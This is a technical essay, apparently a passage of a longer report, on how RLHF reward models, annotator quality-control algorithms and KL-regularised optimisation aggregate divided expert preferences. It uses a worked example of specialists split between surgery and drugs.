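Votes also don't record how strongly each camp prefers its choice. Suppose the six score surgery 1 point above drugs and the four score it 5 points below. The total is 6 − 20 = −14, so drugs are better on average, but the vote is still six to four for surgery. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that no method can always recover the average of evaluators' scores from pooled comparisons, even with only two evaluators, two answers and unlimited data.

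A developer can do better by recording which labels came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) pairs each label with another from the same evaluator, then uses the pairs to estimate how widely evaluators' preferences vary and to partly correct the training for that variation. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences in the group. Most labellers already answer far more than two questions, so the developer mainly needs to keep an identifier for each labeller.

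### Why drugs come out on top

The gap of 0.41 came from fitting one pair of treatments in isolation. A reward model has to score all three together, which changes the result. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when the model's input omits something that affects the labels, such as the evaluator's identity, the fitted scores rank the answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count, a measure from voting theory, is its average share of wins against the alternatives.

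The reason is fairly simple. At the lowest loss, the slope with respect to each score is zero. If all pairs appear equally often, this means that for every answer *a*

$$\sum_{b \ne a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \ne a} P(a \succ b).$$

The left side is the share of the votes the model predicts *a* will win, and the right side is the share *a* actually wins. A higher score always means a larger predicted share, so the answer with the largest actual share must have the highest score.

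In the ten-specialist case, surgery wins 6 votes against drugs and 6 against waiting, for a total of 12. Drugs win 4 against surgery and 10 against waiting, for a total of 14. Waiting wins 4 votes, all against surgery. Drugs therefore get the highest score, although six of the ten specialists prefer surgery to drugs.

Solving the equations puts drugs 0.31 above surgery and surgery 1.24 above waiting. The resulting predictions miss the vote on every pair.

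| Comparison | Share of specialists | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery over drugs | 60% | 42% |
| Surgery over waiting | 60% | 78% |
| Drugs over waiting | 100% | 82% |

The totals still match, since surgery has 60 + 60 = 120 in one column and 42 + 78 = 120 in the other. The model cannot represent that the four who prefer drugs also rank surgery below waiting.

Reducing the votes to majority labels reverses the outcome. Surgery wins both of its contests by six to four, so it gets the highest score and drugs come second. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. A model trained on the majorities therefore favours surgery, while one trained on every vote favours drugs. Most people would regard the developer's decision about which labels to use as data processing, not a choice between treatments.

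### When the compromise is a good one

There is a reasonable case for drugs. All ten specialists rank them first or second, whereas four rank surgery last. If a model must make a single recommendation and can't find out how the patient feels about risk, an option that nobody ranks last is attractive. The rule also works well when the variation is just noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if evaluators' deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions, the fitted scores rank the answers by average utility.

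The case is weaker when the middle option is mediocre. Shirali and colleagues give the example of three equally large groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, but medium summaries get the highest Borda count. A compromise is also the wrong response if the specialists disagree because four of them overlooked a scan, since showing them the scan would be better.

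Siththaranjan and colleagues use a chatbot for university applicants to show how a minority with a lot at stake can lose out. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

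### The answers on the ballot

The Borda count also depends on which answers the evaluators see. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the choice of answers, together with the instructions and the comparison procedure, as "ballot design". Let *w* be the share of candidate answers that recommend waiting. Against other answers, surgery does 10 percentage points better than drugs, but against waiting it does 40 points worse. Its lead in the Borda count is therefore

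$$0.1\,(1 - w) - 0.4\,w = 0.1 - 0.5\,w.$$

Drugs come first if more than a fifth of the answers recommend waiting, and surgery comes first if fewer do. The ranking can change without any specialist changing her mind, because it depends on how often waiting is recommended in the candidate answers the language model wrote. Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a survey of 5,101 Americans about electric cars, where a modest change in how often each response appeared as an alternative changed which one ranked first.

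Paraphrases can have this effect too. With one answer for each treatment, a third of the candidates recommend waiting and the drug answer ranks first. If the developer adds two rewordings of the surgery answer and one of the drug answer, only a sixth recommend waiting and surgery ranks first. Procaccia and colleagues reduce the problem by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. In a small experiment with language models as the evaluators, near-duplicates changed the scores much less under their method than under the usual one. But someone has to define resemblance, and a program that compares texts may treat two treatment plans that differ only in a dose as duplicates, even if one dose is lethal.

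Evaluators who understand the rule can exploit it. If three of the six specialists who favour surgery falsely claim to prefer waiting to drugs, drugs drop from 14 wins to 11 and surgery comes first with 12. Paid annotators rarely have a reason to lie, but a professional body that expects a model to influence practice might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites work by Kleine Buening and colleagues on the Median-of-MLEs, a defence that approximately removes the incentive to lie.

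### How badly one score can fail

If every answer can have its own score, the fitted scores preserve a unanimous preference, because an answer that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda count. Real reward models calculate all scores from shared parameters, which weakens this guarantee. Suppose two drug plans differ only in that one omits a kidney test, and all ten specialists prefer the plan with the test. The texts differ so little that this pair may hardly affect the total loss. The parameters that best fit thousands of disputed comparisons could then give the plan without the test a slightly higher score.

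Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that such failures can occur in several restricted types of reward model, including simple neural networks with one hidden layer. For the simplest type, in which the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, they show that the guarantee holds in an idealised case where the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly. The results don't measure how often failures occur in large reward models.

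Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a method can fall short of the best possible average utility. They assume that each evaluator's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that each evaluator chooses according to her own Bradley–Terry model. The parameter η measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If each person provides one comparison, every method will, for some population, fall short by a factor of about η/2. With η at 10, the best answer could be worth five times as much on average as the one the method selects. When η is large, the standard approach of fitting one score has a worst case at least twice as bad, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model can make it far worse.

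These are worst cases over all possible populations, and the results for a typical group of specialists may be much better. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues later revisited the question in a 2026 paper and called the standard method "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its title. Their paper is cited in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026).

In the analysis by Gölz and colleagues, Nash learning from human feedback has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility. Instead of fitting a single score, it looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of the comparisons against those of any other policy. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, that policy mixes several answers. The ten specialists' preferences don't form a cycle, because surgery beats both alternatives by six to four. Without a penalty for drift, the method would therefore recommend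 surgery every time, which does nothing for the four specialists in the minority.

### Split votes in real datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provided early evidence of how reward models handle split votes. The researchers obtained the individual judgments behind two public datasets of ordinary chatbot requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between ratings as a preference. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where everyone had at most a slight preference.

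The researchers then read samples of the split pairs and classified the causes, of which a pair could have several.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Matters of taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Disputes over how to refuse a request accounted for another 20% in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2. The researchers agreed only moderately on how to classify the disagreements (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). Still, most of the disagreements seem to come from differences in what people wanted.

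Reward models scored the two answers in a pair almost as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. For one model, trained on combined ratings from HelpSteer2, the average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.34 when they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap could identify a pair that split annotators. On a measure where guessing gives 0.5, Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels got 0.458 and 0.482 on the two datasets.

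Training on every vote did not help, with results of 0.438 and 0.489. This is surprising, because it should produce a small gap between scores when the vote is close. It did make the models less confident overall. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average predicted chance for the higher-scoring answer fell from 79% to 67%. Training on every vote may have failed to help because a reward model has to generalise from a few votes per pair, and split pairs often contain answers that differ sharply in length or style. A model that has learned the average preference for detail would score such answers far apart. Zhang and colleagues got better results from reward models that predict a distribution of scores.

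The annotators were not professionals arguing about their own field, so the list of causes may not apply to surgeons. But professionals also vote on whole texts. If the answer that recommends surgery is shorter and better organised, some may vote for it because of its length and organisation rather than its recommendation.

### Letting evaluators accept more than one answer

A forced choice produces a winner even if the evaluator would be happy with either answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, removed the forced choice in a study of 20 Malaysian participants. They took topics from local online discussions and collected three AI-written answers to each of 107 prompts. Three participants judged each answer separately as acceptable or not and gave a short reason.

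For 85 of the prompts, or 79%, two or more answers each had majority support, meaning at least two of the three participants accepted them. Only 21 prompts had a single answer with majority support, and one had none. Keeping only the most accepted answer also understated the support for answers in the third position, which were the top choice for only 14 prompts but were accepted by a majority for 73.

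The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure therefore shows that people were often willing to accept several answers, but not that particular prompts have several valid ones. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that some prompts do, because they show that some of the rejected runners-up made sense from a local or practical point of view. The participants were also lay people, chosen for their range of ages and ethnic backgrounds. Specialists might accept fewer treatment plans, since they can see more ways for a plan to fail.

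Other formats let experts record a tie or the strength of their preference. To compare the formats, suppose there are two panels of ten experts. In the divided panel, six strongly prefer surgery, four strongly prefer drugs, and each side considers the other plan unacceptable. In the relaxed panel, two slightly prefer surgery, eight have no preference, and all ten consider both plans acceptable.

| Format | Divided panel | Relaxed panel |
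|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 6 surgery, 4 drugs | 6 surgery, 4 drugs (if the eight split evenly) |
| Choice with ties | 6 surgery, 4 drugs | 2 surgery, 8 ties |
| Strength, from +2 for surgery to −2 for drugs | six +2, four −2 | two +1, eight 0 |
| Separate acceptability ratings | 6 accept surgery, 4 accept drugs | 10 accept surgery, 10 accept drugs |

All three alternatives distinguish the panels, but each has a weakness. A tie can mean that both answers are good, that both are bad, or that the specialist can't tell, so a developer would need a separate option for each. Strength ratings bring back level noise, because one specialist's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Acceptability ratings lose the order of preference. If all ten specialists in the relaxed panel preferred surgery but still found drugs acceptable, the last row of the table would look the same.

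In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue that binary comparisons overlook the diversity of evaluators and that developers need three-way preferences. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time an evaluator takes to choose, which is easier to collect, can indicate how strong the preference is.

A richer format helps only if the training uses it. Bradley–Terry models usually count a tie as half a win for each answer. On the relaxed panel, surgery then gets 6 wins (2 outright and 4 from ties) and drugs get 4, all from ties, so the fitted gap is again 0.41.

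## Quality control that scores experts by agreement

Before training on these labels, a developer has to decide which ones to trust. Data firms test people on questions with known answers, compare their answers with those of their peers, and have reviewers approve their work. Anyone who scores below a threshold may lose the work or earn less. Comparing people with their peers is cheap because it needs no answer key, but it gives a low score to a specialist who holds a minority view, however good she is.

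### What workers and firms report

Reviewer approval is well documented. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data, advertises for a quality-control reviewer in *AI Training Scenarios*. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers in this industry for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), also published in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Some of them write rubrics, and others grade those rubrics. Mercor takes people off a project if they can't keep up with its rising demands and shrinking time limits. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes internal documents for contractors who review other contractors' work, partly to catch those who use AI. Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

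The evidence on tests with set answers comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the union AWU-CWA and the non-profit TechEquity, based on a survey of 160 American data workers and 15 interviews. A Telus worker said the company rates people weekly on quality-control tasks. Another worker, at GlobalLogic, described a 97% accuracy target based on instructions that didn't cover many of the answers people had to rate. In the survey, 86% of respondents said their employer's metrics for staying in good standing were somewhat or very unclear.

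*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces Varsha Bansal's investigation of GlobalLogic, which supplies Google with raters, some of them with doctorates. One rater said that several people rate the same case and hold a "consensus meeting" if their ratings differ. In these meetings, the rater said, the more domineering of the two "bullied the other into changing their answers". Google says that such ratings help to measure its systems but don't directly affect its models. A business expert who had worked for Outlier, another data firm, told CWA that someone without that expertise had marked down the expert's answer. Managers advised doing more tasks to raise the average instead of appealing.

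Pay cuts are also documented, but not as a penalty for individual scores. A worker told Business Insider that Mercor had closed one project and replaced it with a similar one that paid $10 less an hour. Firms are known to compare ratings, review experts' work and remove people, but it is an inference that a surgeon would lose work or pay for repeatedly preferring drugs. The inference is plausible wherever a firm measures quality by agreement, and the standard algorithms for doing so show how it would happen.

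### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often clinicians made mistakes in patients' records when nobody knew the true entry. Their method alternates between guessing the right answers and guessing who is reliable:

1. Start with the vote shares. If three of five experts choose surgery, surgery has a 60% chance of being right.
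2. Treat these chances as correct. For each expert, work out how often she gives each answer when a particular answer is right. Also work out how common each right answer is.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the chance that each answer is right, so that votes from reliable experts count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Many versions start from the majority verdict instead of the vote shares. One of them is by Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, who write step 3 as

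$$\gamma_{ic} = \frac{\mu_c \prod_r \pi_r[c, y_{ir}]}{\sum_{c'} \mu_{c'} \prod_r \pi_r[c', y_{ir}]}.$$

$\gamma_{ic}$ is the chance that *c* is the right answer for case *i*, $\mu_c$ is how common that answer is, and $\pi_r[c, y_{ir}]$ is how often expert *r* gives $y_{ir}$, her answer for case *i*, when *c* is right. Multiplying the experts' terms makes sense only if the experts make mistakes independently.

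In this example, five specialists each choose surgery or drugs for the same ten patients. Ana, Ben and Cara belong to the majority school, and Dev and Eva to the minority. All five choose surgery for three patients and drugs for another three. For the remaining four, the majority school chooses surgery and the minority school chooses drugs.

By vote shares, surgery is right for 3 + 4 × 0.6 = 5.4 patients and drugs for 4.6. Dev therefore chose drugs in 2.4 of the 5.4 patients for whom surgery was right, and never chose surgery when drugs were right. Ana chose surgery in 1.6 of the 4.6 patients for whom drugs were right, and never chose drugs when surgery was right. For a disputed patient, step 3 compares

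$$\text{surgery: } 0.54 \times 1^3 \times \left(\tfrac{2.4}{5.4}\right)^2 = 0.107, \qquad \text{drugs: } 0.46 \times \left(\tfrac{1.6}{4.6}\right)^3 \times 1^2 = 0.019.$$

The chance that surgery is right rises from 60% to 0.107 / 0.126, or 85%.

| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that surgery is right for a disputed patient | 60% | 85% | 99% |
| Estimated accuracy of Ana, Ben and Cara | 84% | 94% | almost 100% |
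| Estimated accuracy of Dev and Eva | 76% | 66% | 60% |

The patients are the same in every column. The algorithm treats three people who learned the same theory as independent sources of evidence, so each round increases its confidence in their shared view and lowers its estimate of Dev and Eva's accuracy. Dev and Eva are penalized for being consistent, because they dissent on every patient of this kind.

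The algorithm then applies the lower estimate to their votes on new cases. Suppose Ana, Dev and Eva see an eleventh patient, and Ana chooses surgery while the other two choose drugs. Using the error rates recalculated after the first round, the algorithm still gives surgery a 75% chance of being right.

### MACE and CrowdTruth

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, built a simpler model for online workers, some of whom click through tasks without reading them. It describes how each label comes about:

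1. Each case has one true label, and every label is equally likely beforehand.
2. For each case, annotator *j* makes an honest attempt with probability $\theta_j$. Otherwise she is "spamming".
3. If she makes an honest attempt, she gives the true label.
4. If she is spamming, she picks a label according to a fixed habit $\xi_j$, which has nothing to do with the case.

The chance that she gives label *a* when the true label is *T* is therefore

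$$P(a \mid T) = \theta_j\,[a = T] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a),$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. The researchers find the values of θ and ξ that best explain all the labels, again by alternating between the true labels and the annotators. One version adds a prior assumption that annotators mostly either try or don't care.

After the algorithm settles on surgery for the four disputed patients, surgery is the "true" label for seven patients, and Dev chose it for three of them. Without the prior, the best fit for Dev is θ = 3/7, or 43%, and a habit of always choosing drugs. In this model, those values describe someone who ignores the file more than half the time and clicks "drugs", even though Dev has a coherent view of when to operate.

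CrowdTruth, another common method, is meant to be more lenient. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) defines an annotator's quality score as her agreement with other annotators multiplied by her agreement with the pooled answers, and gives less weight to cases that divide everyone. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of one worker who disagrees with 19 others and is penalized heavily, while the penalty is smaller when the votes are evenly spread. A six-to-four split should therefore lower the four specialists' scores less than a nine-to-one split would lower a lone dissenter's, but their scores still fall.

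### Why firms check agreement anyway

Some dissent deserves a low score. One contractor told Cox they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. And if nine specialists see a tumour on a scan and the tenth doesn't, the tenth reading is the one to check first.

These algorithms work well when questions have right answers. Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks for which experts had supplied an answer key. With the prior, its trust estimates correlated with annotators' real accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91 on all three. The correlations for average kappa were 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. MACE also recovered 93% of the correct labels on one task, compared with 90% for a majority vote, but it gained only one point on the second task and nothing on the third. In simulations by Bonagiri and colleagues, the Dawid–Skene method kept its error low even when 40%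 of annotators were adversarial, while majority voting got much worse.

Hovy and colleagues also object that removing people for low agreement always raises agreement among those who remain, however good the removed people were, and that the process has no natural stopping point until only one annotator is left. MACE gives such people less weight instead of removing them. But it can also be set to withhold labels for the cases where its confidence is lowest, which improves accuracy and would probably discard many of the cases on which professionals are divided.

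### Filters tested on known spammers

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested what filters do when people can legitimately disagree. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered were available, had several labels per item and still included people whom earlier checks had identified as spammers. In one, 123 annotators, including 19 spammers, judged whether 350 items were harmful. In the other, 207 online workers, including 40 spammers, answered 16 questions about their experience of such work.

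The researchers ranked the annotators by MACE, by CrowdTruth and by average kappa, then removed them starting with the lowest-ranked. They compared the average answers of the remaining annotators with those of the known non-spammers. Once a filter had removed more than about 5% of annotators, the remaining annotators' average answers moved further from those of the non-spammers. The filters also tended to reduce the variety of answers, CrowdTruth most of all, even though it allows for ambiguity.

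Stopping at 5% removes six people from the first dataset and ten from the second, so even a perfect filter would leave most of the spammers in. These filters were far from perfect, and on the survey of workers none of them ever classified people more accurately than a rule that removed nobody.

Most spammers had answer patterns much like everyone else's. Those who stood out were less random than sincere annotators, because they gave nearly the same answer every time. Fleisig and colleagues then added artificial spammers to the data. All three filters were good at finding spammers who answered at random. CrowdTruth and kappa failed to find those who always gave the most common answer, because that answer matches other annotators' fairly often. MACE found all of them in the first dataset but did badly in the second.

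The same thing can happen with the ten patients. Someone who clicks "surgery" every time matches the majority on seven of them, while Dev and Eva each match it on six. A firm that removes people with the lowest raw agreement would remove the two doctors first. MACE would do better here, because it would estimate θ at 0 for the clicker and 43% for the doctors.

Both datasets come from online crowds, and the researchers caution that the spammer labels may contain errors. The 5% figure may not apply to professionals, whom firms screen before hiring. On a panel of ten specialists, it would not allow anyone to be removed, since one person is 10% of the panel.

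### A separate right answer for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) changes one assumption in MACE. Each case *i* has a separate true label $T_{ik}$ for each group of annotators *k*, and an annotator who makes an honest attempt gives her own group's label. Spamming works as before. If the developer records that Dev and Eva belong to a different school, the best explanation of their votes is that drugs are the right answer for that school and both are fully competent.

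The researchers simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, who labelled 500 items. Each item had two possible answers and received five labels. They varied how often the groups disagreed, from never to always, and how often annotators spammed, from never to 25% of the time. As the groups disagreed more, older methods recovered fewer of the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them with little loss for the majority. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

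Recovering the answers of a smaller minority takes many more labels. In a second simulation, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's answers when the minority made up 30% of annotators, but even 15 were too few when it made up 10%. Professional panels usually have fewer than 15 members. If three of our ten specialists see each patient, half of the patients will have exactly one specialist from the minority, and a single vote for drugs could be either the minority school's view or one specialist's mistake.

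Using real data, Ivey and colleagues grouped annotators by age, gender, race or education and trained models to predict each group's ratings. NUTMEG's labels improved predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness, perhaps because opinions about offensiveness didn't vary with those traits.

The method also requires the groups to be known in advance. A hospital can record whether a doctor trained as a surgeon, but many schools of thought have no record of who belongs to them. Ivey and colleagues suggest, but did not test, grouping people by how they label. That could count two people as a school because they both click "drugs" every time. And if a whole group shares an error, such as an outdated death rate for the operation, NUTMEG will treat it as that group's right answer.

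### When experts know they are being scored

All of these methods start from the labels experts submit, which may differ from what the experts think. Suppose a firm has ten specialists who all agree on the half of cases that are settled and split six to four on the rest. The firm compares each specialist with one randomly chosen colleague per case and removes anyone who agrees less than 70% of the time.

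A specialist in the minority shares her view with three of her nine colleagues. If she answers honestly, she can expect to agree with them on all the settled cases and a third of the disputed ones, or 67% overall, which falls just short. If she votes for surgery in a fifth of the disputed cases, she reaches 70%, and if she always does so, she reaches 83%. A specialist in the majority reaches 78% by answering honestly, so only the minority has a reason to misreport.

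The pressure on dissenters grows as more of them switch to surgery. An honest dissenter's expected agreement drops to 56% once two of her three allies have switched. If all four switch, the firm records a unanimous vote, and its agreement statistics improve. A soft label would then show 100/0, and NUTMEG would find no second group.

This calculation assumes that specialists know the rule and care more about keeping the work than about giving their real opinion. Neither may be true of a hospital consultant who labels a few cases a month. The assumption is more plausible for the people Dzieza interviewed, some of whom had no other income. One of them, a television writer, began reading instructions with the time-tracking software switched off and working unpaid so that he would look faster. He was adapting to a measure of speed, and it seems likely that some people would adapt their answers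 too. The GlobalLogic rater's account of consensus meetings is more direct evidence, but it comes from one person. Unclear metrics probably don't remove the incentive, since people who don't know the rule can sensibly respond by guessing what a reviewer expects.

### Checking facts, consistency or reasoning instead

A firm can use checks that don't depend on colleagues' opinions. The table compares three checks on the same ten patients. For the second, we assume that later evidence, such as a biopsy, has confirmed the right answer for the six patients on whom all five specialists agreed.

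| | Matches the majority | Right on the six confirmed cases | Gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority specialist | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Minority specialist | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Always clicks "surgery" | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only the confirmed cases separate both doctors from both clickers. Fleisig and colleagues also recommend test questions of this kind, provided they are unambiguous. The answer key must be based on more than its author's judgment, or the test becomes another measure of agreement. Six cases are too few in practice, because a random clicker would get at least five right about 11% of the time. Knowing facts also doesn't guarantee good judgment on harder cases. Some methods use scores on these test questions to weight experts' votes.

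Repeating a case helps find random clickers and measure occasion noise. It doesn't catch people who always give the same answer, who were the easiest spammers to recognise in Fleisig and colleagues' data. It can also unfairly penalise good experts, who often change their minds on difficult material, as the pathologists did with borderline biopsies.

Reviewers can check whether an expert's argument holds up, and accept it even if they prefer another treatment. In the study of written reasons described earlier, annotators judged their own and each other's explanations this way, with names removed. For the ten specialists, a firm could send each explanation to one reviewer from each school and ask only whether it gets the facts of the case right. This takes more expert time than counting votes, and reviewers may still mistake an unfamiliar theory for a bad one.

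A newer problem with written reasons and test questions is that a chatbot can produce good answers to both. According to one of the internal documents Cox obtained, reviewers should not use AI-detection tools, because they are unreliable, and should judge the overall pattern of someone's work. They should also not explain their suspicions to that person, so an honest expert who writes like a chatbot may never find out what went wrong. A short conversation about two or three disputed cases would be harder to fake, and would let a dissenting specialist defend her answer.

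## How optimisation turns a narrow preference into one answer

Even if quality control keeps the specialists' labels and the reward model learns their 60/40 split, training a policy on the reward model's scores can magnify surgery's small lead until the policy recommends surgery for almost every patient.

### From 60/40 to 98/2

The developer usually maximises the same objective as for InstructGPT, the average reward minus a penalty for drift from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

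$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If training reached the best possible policy, each answer's probability would be proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

We can check this with two treatments, surgery and drugs. Let *p* be the probability of surgery and *d* how much higher it scores than drugs, and suppose the starting model gives each treatment a probability of 50%. The slope of the objective is *d* − β ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so at the maximum the odds of surgery are $e^{d/\beta}$. A reward model fitted to six votes for surgery and four for drugs gives *d* = ln 1.5, which makes the odds $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With β at 1, the odds are 1.5 and the policy keeps the 60/40 split. With β at 0.1, they are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the policy chooses surgery 98.3% of the time.

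Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) say in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. The table gives the probability of the majority's choice.

| Vote | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* presents the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. A β of 0.1 then has the same effect as counting one panel's six-to-four vote as the votes of ten independent panels that all split the same way.

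Which treatment optimisation favours depends on the scores. When the developer fits all three treatments together, drugs score 0.31 higher than surgery. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that recommends each treatment equally often, the policy then recommends drugs about 96% of the time.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the penalty prevents complete collapse, since any answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. But that probability can be very small. With β at 0.1, drugs appear in one answer out of 59, and with β at 0.01, in one out of 400 million billion. Some newer methods, such as DAPO, which *Sparse but Critical* (2026) describes, have no explicit penalty.

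Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy almost never gives the answer a minority prefers, even though the reward model represents that preference correctly. Without a penalty, a 51/49 split is enough to cause it. They add that a β of 1 preserves the vote only if the starting model favours neither answer. If the starting model recommends drugs 90% of the time, the policy recommends surgery 14% of the time with β at 1 and 87% with β at 0.1. Surgery becomes the more common recommendation when β falls below about 0.18.

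### Rubric scores and near-ties

The same formula applies to rubric scores. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calculates that with a β of 0.001, which it describes as common, a lead of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as another. One minor criterion on a rubric can produce a lead of 0.1.

GRPO, the usual algorithm for rubric rewards, rescales scores within each group of answers, so a tiny difference in score can have as much effect as a large one. If four answers recommending surgery score 0.70 and four recommending drugs score 0.69, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 0.9 and 0.1. A judge model that scores the surgery answers slightly higher because of their layout could therefore determine which treatment the trained model recommends.

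Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out the policy that such training produces. Suppose surgery always scores higher, the starting model recommends it half the time, and β is 0.04, the default in a popular software library. The trained policy then recommends surgery 98% of the time if it learns from groups of two answers, and 99.96% if the groups are very large. These percentages don't depend on how much higher surgery scores.

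The formula for groups of two also applies when rewards vary. If each pair were judged by a randomly chosen specialist during training, surgery would win 60% of its comparisons with drugs, but the policy would recommend it 91% of the time. Its answers would therefore show little of the disagreement present in every batch of rewards.

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that when two answers earn exactly the same reward, the best policy keeps the starting model's ratio between them, whatever the value of β. In practice, training can favour one answer more strongly than this. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. All but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Presumably an answer that the policy happens to try more often gets reinforced more.

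### Diversity before and after each stage

These formulas describe the end point of ideal training, and real training stops earlier. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* has the most detailed measurements of what happens along the way. It measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, across 15 tasks, for versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The pairwise stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairwise labels without a separate reward model but has the same ideal solution. The table gives changes as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

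| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruction model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning model's steep early loss of diversity probably came from its demonstrations, which two other models had written. Reinforcement learning had little effect on diversity on average, but this is weak evidence about contested preferences because the training had no KL penalty and mostly rewarded answers that a program could check. On school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the original diversity from the instruction model. The versions trained only by reinforcement learning stayed varied but solved 50% to 61% of those problems, compared with 93% for the reasoning model.

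On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, the diversity of the reasoning model's answers fell by 78%. The answers still contradicted one another fairly often, and the researchers could not determine whether this reflected different viewpoints or incoherence.

DPO reduced diversity more in a larger model. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the diversity of poems written by versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3. Out of a maximum of 100%, diversity was 45.4% in the original model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO.

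In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a policy trained with GRPO could ask users about their preferences before helping with a medical reasoning task. It asked eight users with quite different preferences the same three questions in the same order.

### A taste for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the narrowing to the labels. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to predict, so the researchers model the reward as an answer's real merit plus a bonus for typicality:

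$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + b \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

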